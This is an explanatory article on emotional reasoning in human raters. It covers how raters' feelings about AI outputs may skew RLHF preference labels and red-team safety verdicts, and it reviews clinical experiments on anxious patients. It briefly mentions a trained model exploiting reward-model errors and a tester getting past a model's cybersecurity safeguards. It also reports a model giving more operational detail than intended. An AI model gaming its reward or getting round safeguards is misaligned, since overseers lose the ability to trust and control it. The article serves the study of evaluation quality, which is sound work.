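# Emotional reasoning in human raters: how feelings about AI outputs affect preference labels and red-team verdicts

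## How human judgements train and test AI models, and what emotional reasoning is

Companies that build AI language models pay people to judge what the models write. Some compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Others try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour and report what happened. Developers train models on the comparisons and consult the reports when deciding whether a model is safe to release. People in both jobs have feelings about what they read. Emotional reasoning, a term from clinical psychology, means drawing a conclusion about the world from one's own emotional reaction while neglecting other information. When a rater (anyone whose judgement of a model's output is recorded) reasons this way, their feeling is recorded as if it were a finding about the output.

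In a hypothetical case, a user tells a chatbot that she is panicking about tomorrow's presentation and asks it to check one slide. Revenue rose from 40 million to 50 million, which the slide calls growth of 20 per cent. Answer A tells her the slide is wrong, the figure is 25 per cent, and she should fix it. Answer B tells her that nerves are normal, the slide looks fine, and she should get some sleep. A rater, asked which answer is better, finds A cold and B kind, feels a little uncomfortable on the user's behalf, and picks B because it feels better, without taking the few seconds needed to check the division.

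*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a similar pair, a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation, to show what "style" means in a model's answers. Both replies give sound advice, so a rater who prefers the warm one still chooses sound advice. The only difference in the invented case is that the warm reply contains a mistake.

### From a preference label to a trained model

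A preference label records which of two outputs a rater judged better. Developers use these labels in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They start with a model that has only learned to continue text, and train it on sample questions and answers until it replies like an assistant. Then they collect preference labels on its answers.

In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the annotator chats with the model and must choose between two candidate replies. Many forms also ask how strongly the annotator prefers one reply. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers usually discard these degrees before training and keep only "chosen" and "rejected", so the record is the same whether a rater hesitated over B or was certain of it.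 Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong, in which case "chosen" marks the one the rater found less bad.

Before the work starts, the developer and the data vendor agree on long written instructions to guide annotators, including priorities and corner cases. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow these instructions or their own values.

The labels next go into a reward model, a second model that learns to give any answer a score. Most reward models rest on a formula named after Bradley and Terry:

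$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 0.5. If A scores one point higher, raters should pick A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 per cent of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

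Developers don't know the scores beforehand. To estimate them, they take a language model, attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, and train it on the labelled pairs. For each pair they compute a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, and they adjust the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over the dataset. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the correct answer about the slide one point above the kind one. If the rater had chosen the correct answer, the penalty would be 0.31. The rater actually chose the kind answer, so the penalty is 1.31, and the adjustment narrows the gap between the two scores. One such label has little effect among many thousands, but the effects add up when many labels favour the same kind of answer for the same reason.

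The formula has no term for why the rater chose B. Accuracy, warmth, length and the rater's mood can all influence the choice, and the score reflects whatever predicts choices across the dataset. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that developers who treat the score as a measure of what people want assume that each rater has a preference about the answer, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the true signal where raters disagree. The second assumption is doubtful in the slide case, because the preference the rater expressed may have been about manners.

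In the last step, the model under training answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also limit how far it may drift, since the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement and a model that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting its errors. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim as a balance between expected reward and distance from the initial model. A common way to write that balance is

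$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model under training, $x$ a prompt, $y$ the model's answer and $r(x,y)$ the score of that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and answers, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood at the start, KL measures how far the two models' outputs have diverged, and $\beta$ sets the price of diverging. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the labelled pairs directly. The labels do the same work in both methods.

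### Red-teamers and safety verdicts

Red-teaming means testing a system by probing it as an adversary would. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in wargames. They were called "red" because the presumed enemy during the Cold War was Soviet. An AI red-teamer tries to get a model to produce something it should not, such as hateful or dangerous material, before a user does, and documents the attempt so that developers can repair the safeguards.

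Some of the people who do this work are salaried staff, some are outside specialists (OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023), and some are volunteers or crowdworkers. In one early Anthropic project that Gillespie and colleagues describe, several hundred untrained crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful responses, then judged how harmful the responses from their own sessions were.

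That second task produces a safety verdict, which is a rater's or red-teamer's judgement that an output or a model is harmful or acceptable. Social media companies faced the same task earlier. Gillespie and colleagues recall the rule of thumb from the first days of content moderation, "Feel bad? Take it down," which told moderators to base the verdict on how they felt.

Safety verdicts affect release decisions less directly than preference labels affect training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, describes one process for making these decisions. The company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Staff then decide whether a model has reached a threshold, using automated tests, trials of how much the model helps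 people, red-teaming by outside experts and third-party assessments. If they treat a threshold as reached, the model needs matching protections. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons and released it with those protections.

Testers also attack a model's safeguards. One outside firm spent roughly 100 hours on Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards and completed one of the set tasks, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to carry over easily to other tasks. A second firm spent around 16 hours and completed none. The tasks in this kind of test are concrete, so it is fairly clear whether the tester succeeded. Feelings can influence the verdict more when someone must decide whether a reply about self-harm was supportive enough, or whether an answer on a sensitive subject went into too much detail.

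### How much of the judging people still do

AI models now do a large part of this work. A developer can ask a language model which of two answers is better, often giving it written principles or a checklist to judge by, and use its choice as the label. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label less than a cent.

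Developers still use human labels. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which covers every kind of rater discussed so far. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the company's training data. Lambert's book, however, describes the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown.

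Safety testing also mixes human and AI judgement. For the long conversations in its Opus 5 tests, Anthropic had policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model then played that user. Experts then read transcripts and described how the new model behaved differently from its predecessor. They found, among other things, that the new model sometimes gave more operational detail than it should. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports internal and external testing of the model's safeguards alongside automated red-teaming. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most of the system card for that earlier 2026 model consisted of Claude doing the evaluating.

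People judge a shrinking share of the outputs but still write the specifications and read the doubtful transcripts. Lambert expects developers to keep buying human labels, and offers the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. Averaging over many raters reduces noise, but it would not remove an emotional reaction that most of them share, and the rule would then understate the bias in human data.

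### Emotional reasoning

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck introduced the concept of emotional reasoning as part of cognitive therapy, which he developed for depression and later extended to anxiety. Beck held that patients' distress depends heavily on habitual errors in how they interpret events, which he called cognitive distortions and which include emotional reasoning. *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology* (Gangemi, Dahò and Mancini, 2021) quotes Beck, Emery and Greenberg's description of anxious patients, who "use their feelings to validate their thoughts". The patient in their example expects to feel anxious when asking someone for a date and concludes that there must be something to fear. This conclusion makes the patient more anxious, which seems to confirm the fear further, and the cycle repeats.

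Clinicians call the step at the centre of that circle ex-consequentia reasoning, from the Latin for "from the consequence". A plainer name is the feeling-as-proof inference. Set out in full, it goes:

> If there is danger, I feel anxious.
> I feel anxious.
> So there is danger.

Logicians call this pattern affirming the consequent. It is invalid because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The first line covers only what happens when there is danger, and other things might also make a person anxious. Similarly, a wet street does not prove that it rained, because a street-cleaning truck may have passed. The rater in the opening case reasoned the same way, from "bad answers put me off" and "this answer puts me off" to "this is the bad answer".

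If danger always makes me anxious and I am not anxious, it follows that there is no danger. But a red-teamer can rely on this inference only if every harmful output upsets them, which isn't true when months of the work have numbed them or when the harmful material is blandly written.

A feeling can be evidence without being proof. Imagine 100 outputs, of which 5 are harmful, and a rater who feels uneasy at 4 of the harmful ones and at 19 of the 95 harmless ones. An output that makes this rater uneasy has about a 17 per cent chance of being harmful, more than three times the 5 per cent chance for outputs overall, but about five in six of the uneasy reactions are false alarms. How much a feeling is worth as evidence therefore depends on how often it occurs when nothing is wrong, which has to be measured. The patient and the rater both make the mistake of treating the feeling as conclusive and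 ignoring better information. Experiments by Arntz and colleagues clearly found this tendency in anxious patients, but researchers disagree about whether people without an anxiety disorder show it to any great extent.

The source of the feeling also matters. An integral feeling is caused by the thing being judged, like the sting of the curt reply about the slide. An incidental feeling has another cause but is present during the judgement. For example, a rater who has just read a graphic account of abuse may still be shaken when judging the next item, a harmless question about tax. Gangemi and colleagues note that people find it hard to distinguish how they feel about a thing from how they feel at that moment. In a study they cite, Schwarz and Clore asked people to describe either a bad or a good event from their lives; those who described a bad one then reported less satisfaction with life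 as a whole.

Unlike an incidental feeling, an integral feeling carries some information about the output, but that information may concern the wrong property. The rater's discomfort accurately reflected the curtness of the reply, but it had no bearing on whether 25 per cent was the right figure.

There are three competing views on how developers should treat such feelings. The first is that a feeling is a bias that reflects the rater rather than the answer, so a label based on it is inaccurate. The second is that the feeling is evidence, because a rater's discomfort can reveal a real fault that users would also mind and that no checklist mentions. The third is that the feeling is a symptom of a badly posed question. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that a word like "helpful" means "informative" to one annotator and "emotionally supportive" to another. A rater who chose the kind answer may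 therefore have been right about which answer was more emotionally supportive.

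## What experiments on anxious patients found

Beck's account of emotional reasoning came from conversations with patients. In 1995 the Dutch psychologists Arntz, Rauner and van den Hout designed an experiment to test it, which they published as *If I feel anxious, there must be danger*. Almost every later study of the tendency used their task.

Anxious feelings and beliefs about danger usually occur together. Someone who panics in lifts and calls them dangerous may be reasoning from the panic, but may also just believe that lift cables snap. To separate the two, the experimenters kept the facts of a situation the same and changed only the feeling.

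### One lift, four endings

Participants read short stories and imagined the events happening to them. In one story, they are riding a packed lift down from the fifth floor of a department store in Maastricht, and breathing is getting harder. The story has four alternative endings, paraphrased below from the review by Gangemi and colleagues.

| | Calm reaction | Anxious reaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts signal safety** | Another passenger falls into your arms. You smile, because you have liked this person for a while and here is your chance. | You suddenly become very anxious. |
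| **Facts signal danger** | The lift sticks, the ventilator stops and two people faint, one of them into your arms. You smile, for the same reason. | The lift sticks, two people faint, and you suddenly become very anxious. |

After each version, participants rated how dangerous the situation was by marking a 100-millimetre line. They also rated unpleasantness, control and other qualities, but these questions were filler. Three further stories (one about a spider, one about a social occasion and one unrelated to any of the patients' disorders) had four endings each, which brought the total to 16 scripts.

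The emotional-reasoning score is the amount by which the danger rating rises when the story adds an anxious reaction, averaged over the safe and the dangerous facts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(S_{\text{anxious}} - S_{\text{calm}}) + (D_{\text{anxious}} - D_{\text{calm}})}{2}$$

Here $S$ is the danger rating when the facts signal safety and $D$ the rating when they signal danger. Suppose a participant rates the safe lift 15 with the calm ending and 35 with the anxious one, and rates the stuck lift 80 and 84. The anxious reaction added 20 points for the safe lift and 4 for the stuck one, so the score is their average, 12. A score of zero means the reaction made no difference.

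### Patients against controls

Arntz, Rauner and van den Hout gave the task to people with spider phobia, panic disorder or social phobia, to a group with various other anxiety disorders, and to 24 people without a disorder. In their 2022 review, *Is there evidence that emotional reasoning processing underlies emotional disorders in adults?*, Paredes-Mealla, Martínez-Borba and colleagues report that all four patient groups rated the stories as more dangerous when they ended in anxiety, with t values above 3.09 and p below .002. (A t value is a difference divided by the uncertainty in it, and p is the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect.) In the control group, t was 0.49, which corresponds to a p of about .6, so the "p < .05" printed beside it in the review is evidently a misprint.

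The test across all five groups matters more than the separate result for each group, because a significant result in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. The review reports F(4, 174) = 3.73 with p below .001, but an F of that size gives a p of about .006, which is still good evidence of a difference. Patients were also worse than controls at telling the safe scripts from the dangerous ones (t(175) = −7.95).

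The pattern varied little with what the patients feared. Anxiety affected how people with spider phobia judged the lift as well as the spider, and the strength of this effect did not differ significantly between diagnostic groups. The pattern Arntz and colleagues found was apparently a general way of judging danger.

Sources differ on how many people took part. The 1995 paper's abstract lists 52 people with spider phobia, while the table in the 2022 review lists nine. Adding the 41 people with panic disorder, 38 with social phobia, 31 with other disorders and 24 controls gives a total of either 186 or 143. (The table's own total, 133, matches neither.) The second number in F(4, 174) shows that the abstract's figure is correct. For a comparison of five groups, it equals the number of people minus five, so about 179 people must have supplied usable ratings. That is too many for a total of 143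 but consistent with 186 if a few answers were missing.

Whichever figure is right, the finding about healthy people comes from only 24 participants. Their perceived danger rose by an average of about 0.1 standard deviations, but with so small a group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5.

### The smile in the lift

The calm ending is pleasant rather than neutral. The passenger smiles because something delightful has happened, which may make the lift seem safer. The score would then combine two effects, fear raising the danger rating and pleasure lowering it. Suppose the participant above would have rated the safe lift 25 if the story had ended neutrally, with someone watching the floor numbers change. Half of the 20-point gap between the smiling and anxious endings would then be due to pleasure.

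Other scripts have the same feature. *Omdat het zo voelt…* (Dutch for "because it feels that way"; Lommen, Engelhard and Arntz, 2015) reuses a story from the earlier studies in which someone gives a speech at a party. The calm speaker feels relaxed and enjoys the room's attention. The facts are not perfectly matched between versions either. In the stuck-lift story, the ventilator stops only in the smiling version, which should make that version more dangerous and so lower the score.

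Pleasure alone cannot easily explain why patients differed from controls, since both groups read the same endings. Patients would have to find the flirtation more reassuring than controls did, which is possible but not the obvious guess. The smile is a bigger problem for estimating how large the effect of fear is.

Tiba (2018), in *Feelings-As-Embodied Information*, offers another explanation. Arntz and colleagues told participants to judge the events as if they were happening to them, and anxious people may imagine anxiety more vividly. If so, the two groups could reason in the same way from feelings of different strength. The task didn't measure how strongly participants felt the anxiety they were asked to imagine, so the results can't rule this out.

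### Veterans, disgust and guilt

In *Emotion- and intrusion-based reasoning in Vietnam veterans*, Engelhard and colleagues (2001) gave three of the stories to 15 veterans with chronic post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 15 without it. Veterans with PTSD took an anxious reaction as a sign of danger, while the others relied on the facts, a significant difference (F(1, 28) = 6.20, p = .019). A second set of stories replaced anxiety with intrusions, which are unwanted memories of a trauma, and gave a similar result (F(1, 28) = 8.25, p = .008).

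Further analysis suggested that the distressing reaction made the situation seem dangerous largely by making it seem uncontrollable. Thirty people are too few to establish this firmly. If it holds, though, inferring danger from distress seems less foolish, because a person who panics in a stuck lift may really be less able to cope with it.

Lommen and colleagues compared patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients with other anxiety disorders and healthy controls. Both patient groups inferred danger from anxiety to a similar extent. Only the obsessive-compulsive patients also rated a situation as more dangerous when the story included a feeling of responsibility. The controls inferred danger from anxiety too, but only when the facts indicated safety. The study was exploratory and appeared as a conference paper, and Gangemi and colleagues summarise it without sample sizes, so it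 deserves less weight than the other studies.

Disgust has a similar effect. In 2013 the Dutch psychologist Johan Verwoerd and colleagues wrote stories about everyday contact with dirt, such as touching a parking meter, and varied whether the person in them felt disgusted. They compared 31 volunteers whose fear of contamination was in the clinical range with 27 who had little such fear. When a story involved little real threat, volunteers rated the risk of falling ill as higher if the person in it felt disgusted (t(58) = 6.82, p < .001). The effect was larger in the fearful group (F(1, 56) = 4.05, p < .05).

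Verwoerd, van Hout and de Jong (2016), in *Disgust- and anxiety-based emotional reasoning in non-clinical fear of vomiting*, then removed the pleasant ending from the comparison stories. From 144 volunteers they selected the 35 most afraid of vomiting and 38 of the least afraid, and gave them eight stories about objectively safe situations. In one, a runner with an odd feeling in the stomach comes home and, depending on the version, takes a banana, suddenly feels disgusted or suddenly feels anxious. Adding either emotion raised danger ratings across the two groups (F(1, 71) = 15.66, p < .001), so the effect does not depend on a pleasant ending in the comparison story. The fearful group's danger ratings did not rise significantly more than the other group's (p = .15), but its estimates of the risk of falling ill did (F(1, 71) = 5.87, p < .05).

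The runner's story also has a weakness, because sudden disgust on top of an odd stomach sounds like nausea, which is a symptom of illness. A reader who thinks illness is more likely in that version is therefore right to count the feeling as one of the facts.

In all these studies the feeling was part of a story, but Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout (2007) induced a real one in *Feeling guilty as a source of information about threat and performance*. They asked 120 people to write about an event in their lives that involved guilt, anxiety or neither. The participants then judged situations unrelated to that event, so the feeling was incidental. In one, they were in the pub and remembered that they might have left the shutters open at home. Those who had written about guilt thought a burglary more likely and more serious than those who had written about anxiety did.

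Looking back in 2021, Gangemi and colleagues describe the effect as confined to people who are generally prone to guilt. But Paredes-Mealla and colleagues report that the interaction between guilt-proneness and the writing task was not statistically significant (F(2, 114) = 2.3, p = .1). The study therefore supports an effect of induced guilt better than it supports the claim that only guilt-prone people show it.

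### Why depression looks different

If emotional reasoning occurs in emotional disorders generally, depressed people should show it too, perhaps by inferring from their sadness that they have failed. Berle and Moulds (2013) adapted the task to test this in *Emotional Reasoning Processes and Dysphoric Mood*. Students rated stories about friendships, exams and relationships on such things as how worthless or incompetent each situation made them look. The comparison endings were meant to be emotionally neutral.

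In the first study, 42 students with at least mild depressive symptoms scored no higher than the 28 students with few or none, after correction for multiple comparisons. Both groups scored above zero on nearly every rating. In the second study, of 118 students, depressive symptoms correlated modestly (.23 to .33) with three of the four scores that concerned the self. No correlation exceeded .10 after the researchers controlled for anxiety symptoms, so anxiety may account for the link.

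A companion study of 78 people found the same for clinical depression. The 27 who were currently depressed scored somewhat higher than the rest, but the difference was not significant. Berle and Moulds suggest that anxious people watch their own feelings for signs of threat, while depressed people dwell on past losses and attend less to how they feel now. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, and nobody had validated the adapted task.

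Berle and Moulds also tested whether people who scored high on emotional reasoning were just poor at logic. They used a version of the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to find out if a rule is false. Scores on the two tasks were almost unrelated. Where there was a link, students who were better at looking for disproof scored slightly higher on emotional reasoning, with correlations of .20 and .24.

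### Whether healthy people do it too

The 1995 controls and the 15 veterans without PTSD seemed to rely on the facts, but later non-clinical samples did not. Berle and Moulds concluded that most people engage in emotional reasoning to some extent, and noted that even the 1995 controls tended to do so. They also cited the veterans study as support, though according to its abstract, veterans without PTSD inferred danger from objective information.

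The lift story gave stronger evidence of emotional reasoning than they acknowledged. They included it in both studies and wrote that the scores on it did not suggest emotional reasoning. Yet in the second study, the anxious reaction raised the danger rating by an average of 9.80 points among 118 students (SD = 23.13), which is more than four standard errors above zero. Anxious students did not drive this rise, since the score's correlation with anxiety symptoms was .01. The story came from the 1995 paper, so the smile may account for part of the rise.

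Dividing the average rise by its standard deviation allows a rough comparison between studies. The table also includes the patients whom Berle and colleagues tested in 2016, before therapy for anxiety.

| Participants | Number | Average rise in danger rating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in the 1995 study | 24 | 0.10 |
| Students, lift story only (Berle and Moulds) | 118 | 0.42 |
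| Volunteers with high or low fear of vomiting (Verwoerd and colleagues) | 73 | 0.46 |
| Patients before therapy for anxiety (Berle and colleagues) | 36 | 1.18 |

The stories differed, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but the students' 0.42 is within the range consistent with the 1995 controls' results. The simplest interpretation is that ordinary adults infer danger from anxiety, anxious patients do so considerably more, and a sample of 24 people was too small to detect the smaller effect.

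Lommen's healthy controls showed the effect only when the facts of the story signalled safety, as they did in all the stories about vomiting. When a lift is stuck and people are fainting, the facts already put the danger rating near the top of the scale, so a feeling can add little. Because the score averages safe and dangerous versions, it halves an effect that occurs only in the safe ones. This is another reason the 1995 study could have missed it.

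The students' scores also varied widely. If they followed a bell curve, about a third of the students scored zero or below, meaning that the anxious ending did not make the lift seem more dangerous to them. A single story is not enough to identify these students, because the correlation between a student's lift score and the same score eight weeks later was only .21, compared with .53 to .74 for the depression-related scores, which drew on several stories.

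Gangemi and colleagues report that nearly all children infer danger from anxiety to some extent, and that this tendency weakens with cognitive development between the ages of 10 and 13. They take this to mean that adults who keep the tendency are at greater risk of a disorder. If students with few symptoms also keep it, the strength of the tendency probably matters more than its presence.

### The vicious circle

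People with an anxiety disorder have many chances to discover that their fears are wrong. Someone who fears lifts, for example, has usually ridden in dozens without harm. Engelhard and Arntz (2005), in *The fallacy of ex-consequentia reasoning and the persistence of PTSD*, argued that such beliefs survive because treating a feeling as proof of danger stops people from recognising a false alarm. A safe ride ought to weaken the fear, but a passenger who was terrified throughout, and who treats terror as evidence, will remember a narrow escape, which restarts the circle that Beck described.

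Lommen, Engelhard and Arntz point out that avoidance helps keep the circle going, because a person who always takes the stairs learns nothing about whether lifts are safe. People may also treat their avoidance as evidence of danger. In *Behavior as information*, Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout (2012) repeated the crossed design with safety behaviour, such as avoiding or washing, in place of a feeling. They tested 31 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, 22 with panic disorder, 17 with social phobia and 31 controls. The patients inferred danger from the safety behaviour as well as from the facts, while controls relied mainly on the facts. The inference "I avoid it, so it must be dangerous" is invalid in the same way as the inference from anxiety.

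If the circle exists, people who reason this way should recover less well. Lommen, Engelhard and Arntz cite two studies that found this. Among witnesses of a train disaster, those with more emotional reasoning soon afterwards had more chronic PTSD symptoms later. Among patients treated for an anxiety disorder, emotional reasoning at the end of treatment predicted relapse, as did remaining symptoms. Berle and Moulds report that emotional reasoning predicted later anxiety in young people. *Emotional reasoning and parent-based reasoning in non-clinical children* (Morren and colleagues, 2008) examined this relationship in 122 children aged 8 to 14.

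The exception is Berle and Moulds's own study of students, in which emotional reasoning scores predicted neither depressive nor anxiety symptoms eight weeks later, after accounting for initial symptoms. Most of the students had no disorder to maintain and eight weeks is a short time, so this result does not rule out the idea that emotional reasoning helps maintain a disorder. Even where scores do predict later symptoms, a third factor, such as a more reactive nervous system, could produce both the reasoning and the symptoms. Engelhard and Arntz called the evidence for a causal role tentative. Firmer evidence would require studies that change the tendency to reason this way and then track people's symptoms. In the one training experiment in the 2022 review, spider-fearful students came to rate a live spider as less dangerous but went no closer to it.

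### The 2022 review's verdict

Paredes-Mealla and colleagues searched four databases and found nine eligible articles on adults, published between 1995 and 2016. They concluded that emotional reasoning is involved in several anxiety disorders, but that the evidence does not support a role in depression. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results statistically.

They also reported that more severe anxiety goes with more emotional reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a difference between patients and controls, because anxiety symptoms were unrelated to lift scores in the student sample, and emotional reasoning was unrelated to general anxiety among the veterans.

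The reviewers reported that samples ranged from 30 to 164 people and that only one study justified its sample size. Five studies used students or other people without a diagnosis. Five studies came from the Netherlands, three from Australia and one from Italy, often from the same research groups. The seven studies that compared groups scored between 7 and 9 out of 12 on a quality checklist.

The reviewers also note that nobody had systematically validated the stories, and that people may respond differently to real events. A reader may take "Suddenly you become very anxious" as a hint that something is wrong, since stories seldom mention a feeling for no reason. In seven of the nine studies, people judged danger from stories that told them how they felt. Only the other two studied feelings that participants actually had, one by inducing guilt and the other by putting a live spider on the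 table.

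## The view that raters' feelings bias the labels

People who hold the bias view count it as an error when a preference label changes but the answers don't. Google DeepMind takes this position on human biases in general in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Psychologists have found that people sometimes make choices they would not endorse after more thought. DeepMind expects the same of raters, which would make it harder for a reward model to learn what people really value. Its examples of bias include a tendency to agree, risk aversion and giving extra weight to whatever came first or last. Raters who are tired or don't care may also just pick the longer answer.

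In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) state the assumption behind this view, which is that people hold true preferences that a bias can hide, and that developers should train on the preference a rater would have expressed without the bias. Their method uses a language model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a bias, and the higher the estimate, the less the choice counts in training. They tested the method on questions with a known correct answer, after deliberately marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. Feelings are harder to discount this way because there is no known correct answer for how warm a reply to a grieving person should be.

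Emotional reasoning is not on DeepMind's list, nor is it among the eight biases covered by the smaller of the two datasets that Horter and colleagues used. Applying the clinical findings to raters is an inference, and apparently no one studying annotators has drawn it in those terms. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) come closest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They argue that raters under lasting strain may treat their own reactions as information about an answer's quality, and that their preferences may shift as a result. They base this on Norbert Schwarz's theory of feelings as information and on attachment research, and do not cite the experiments on anxious patients.

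### What should hold if raters reason as patients do

If raters reason as the patients did, an uneasy rater should judge the same output more harmful than a calm rater does.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with nine crowdworkers who were labelling tweets about women. One worker labelled a tweet as hate speech, saying it "feels like hate speech just because it feels really aggressive". That is close to treating a feeling as proof, though the worker also said the tweet wasn't really irritating, so "feels" may have meant only "seems". The same worker gave a clearer example of an incidental feeling, saying that they might choose "non-hate speech" on a day when they were annoyed at how sensitive everyone is. A bad mood would then make the label more lenient, whereas anxiety made patients rate danger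 higher. The workers said they usually put the task instructions ahead of their own views, because a requester can refuse to pay for work that ignores the instructions.

The effect of a rater's feelings should depend on the output. Paredes-Mealla and colleagues found that anxious people and controls differed mainly when a story contained no objective danger. Uneasy raters should therefore make most of their mistakes by flagging harmless outputs, such as an accurate but frightening account of how a cancer progresses. Unease should hardly change their verdict on instructions for a weapon. Feelings should also affect verdicts on ambiguous outputs, where the facts don't settle the question, but this is a further guess because the stories in the study were clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

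The topic should matter less. In the 1995 experiment, people with spider phobia also inferred danger from anxiety in the lift. So a red-teamer whose worst sessions were about child abuse should also overrate the harm in outputs about medicine or politics. But the kind of feeling may matter. In the burglary experiment, guilt raised people's estimates of risk more than anxiety did, so unpleasant feelings may not all inflate every risk.

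Some raters should also show the effect more than others. Gangemi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gasper and Clore put people in a bad mood and asked them to estimate risks. People prone to anxiety gave higher estimates, while people low in anxiety did not. A developer could look for the same pattern by giving annotators an anxiety questionnaire and comparing their labels on identical items.

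Red-teamers may be especially susceptible. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) collect reports of red-teamers with nightmares, persistent guilt, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance and symptoms of PTSD. Engelhard and colleagues found that similar symptoms were associated with emotional reasoning in veterans. Knowing that the other party is a machine doesn't prevent distress. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a simulated learner, even if she communicated only by text. *When Testing AI Tests Us* addresses red-teamers' health, not the accuracy of their verdicts. The red-teamers Anthropic surveyed, however, felt positively about the work.

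An incidental mood should affect safety verdicts more easily than preference labels. Scott and Cervone, whose work Gangemi and colleagues also review, found that people in a bad mood set higher standards for performance, even when the mood had nothing to do with the task. A rater with higher standards will call more outputs unacceptable when judging them one at a time. When the rater compares two answers, though, the higher standard lowers both scores equally, so the choice stays the same. A mood can change a preference label only if it changes which kind of answer the rater likes, for example by making a comforting answer more attractive than a brisk one.

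Some researchers already design systems on the assumption that mood affects annotators' work. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning using a mood and fatigue-aware Recommender* (2025) proposes assigning items to annotators partly by their current mood and tiredness. It assumes, without measuring it, that each extra point on a ten-point mood scale raises an annotator's accuracy by 6 per cent. The real relationship is unlikely to be so simple, because the same low mood can go with more care or less. When MacDonald and Davey asked people in a negative mood to correct a text full of errors, those who asked themselves whether they had done as much as they could made more checks than those who asked themselves whether they felt like continuing.

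### A version of the lift task for model outputs

Researchers could test for the effect by adapting the lift story with its four endings. Suppose a user asks how to work underneath a car. A harmless answer explains how to support the car on axle stands, and a harmful one claims that the jack alone will hold it. The experimenter writes a neutral and an unsettling version of each answer. The unsettling version adds a graphic sentence about a mechanic crushed to death. Raters then score how harmful each answer is, from 0 to 100. The averages below are invented.

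| | Neutral version | Unsettling version |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless content** | 20 | 35 |
| **Harmful content** | 70 | 75 |

The unsettling sentence adds 15 points to the harmless answer and 5 to the harmful one, so the average effect of the feeling is 10 points. Harmful content adds 50 points in the neutral version and 40 in the unsettling one, an average of 45. These raters respond far more to the content than to the feeling, but they still show the pattern found in patients, because the feeling has a larger effect when the answer is harmless.

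Whether a 15-point difference matters depends on how the developer uses the ratings. If the developer flags every answer with an average above 30, the unsettling version of the safe advice is flagged and the neutral one is not. With a threshold of 50, neither is flagged.

The design is flawed because the experimenter produces the feeling by rewriting the answer, so the two versions differ in more than their emotional effect. The lift story largely avoided this problem, since the experimenter could make the passenger anxious without altering the lift. Here, the sentence about the mechanic is also a warning, which may stop some readers from trusting the jack and so make the harmful answer less harmful. A sneering tone would instead make an answer worse for the user, so a rater who marks it down may be right.

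One remedy is to vary what raters read beforehand. A random half could read a distressing transcript and the rest a dull one, and then everyone could judge the same four answers. Any reliable difference between the groups would have to come from the raters. In a similar study outside AI, Masland and colleagues showed people threatening, neutral or pleasant pictures, each followed by an unfamiliar face, and asked how trustworthy the face looked. The threatening pictures influenced the ratings of people with several symptoms of borderline personality disorder more than those of the comparison group.

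This version tests only incidental feelings, because an experimenter can't remove an integral feeling, such as hurt at a curt reply, without changing the reply or the rater.

### How a small shift reaches the trained model

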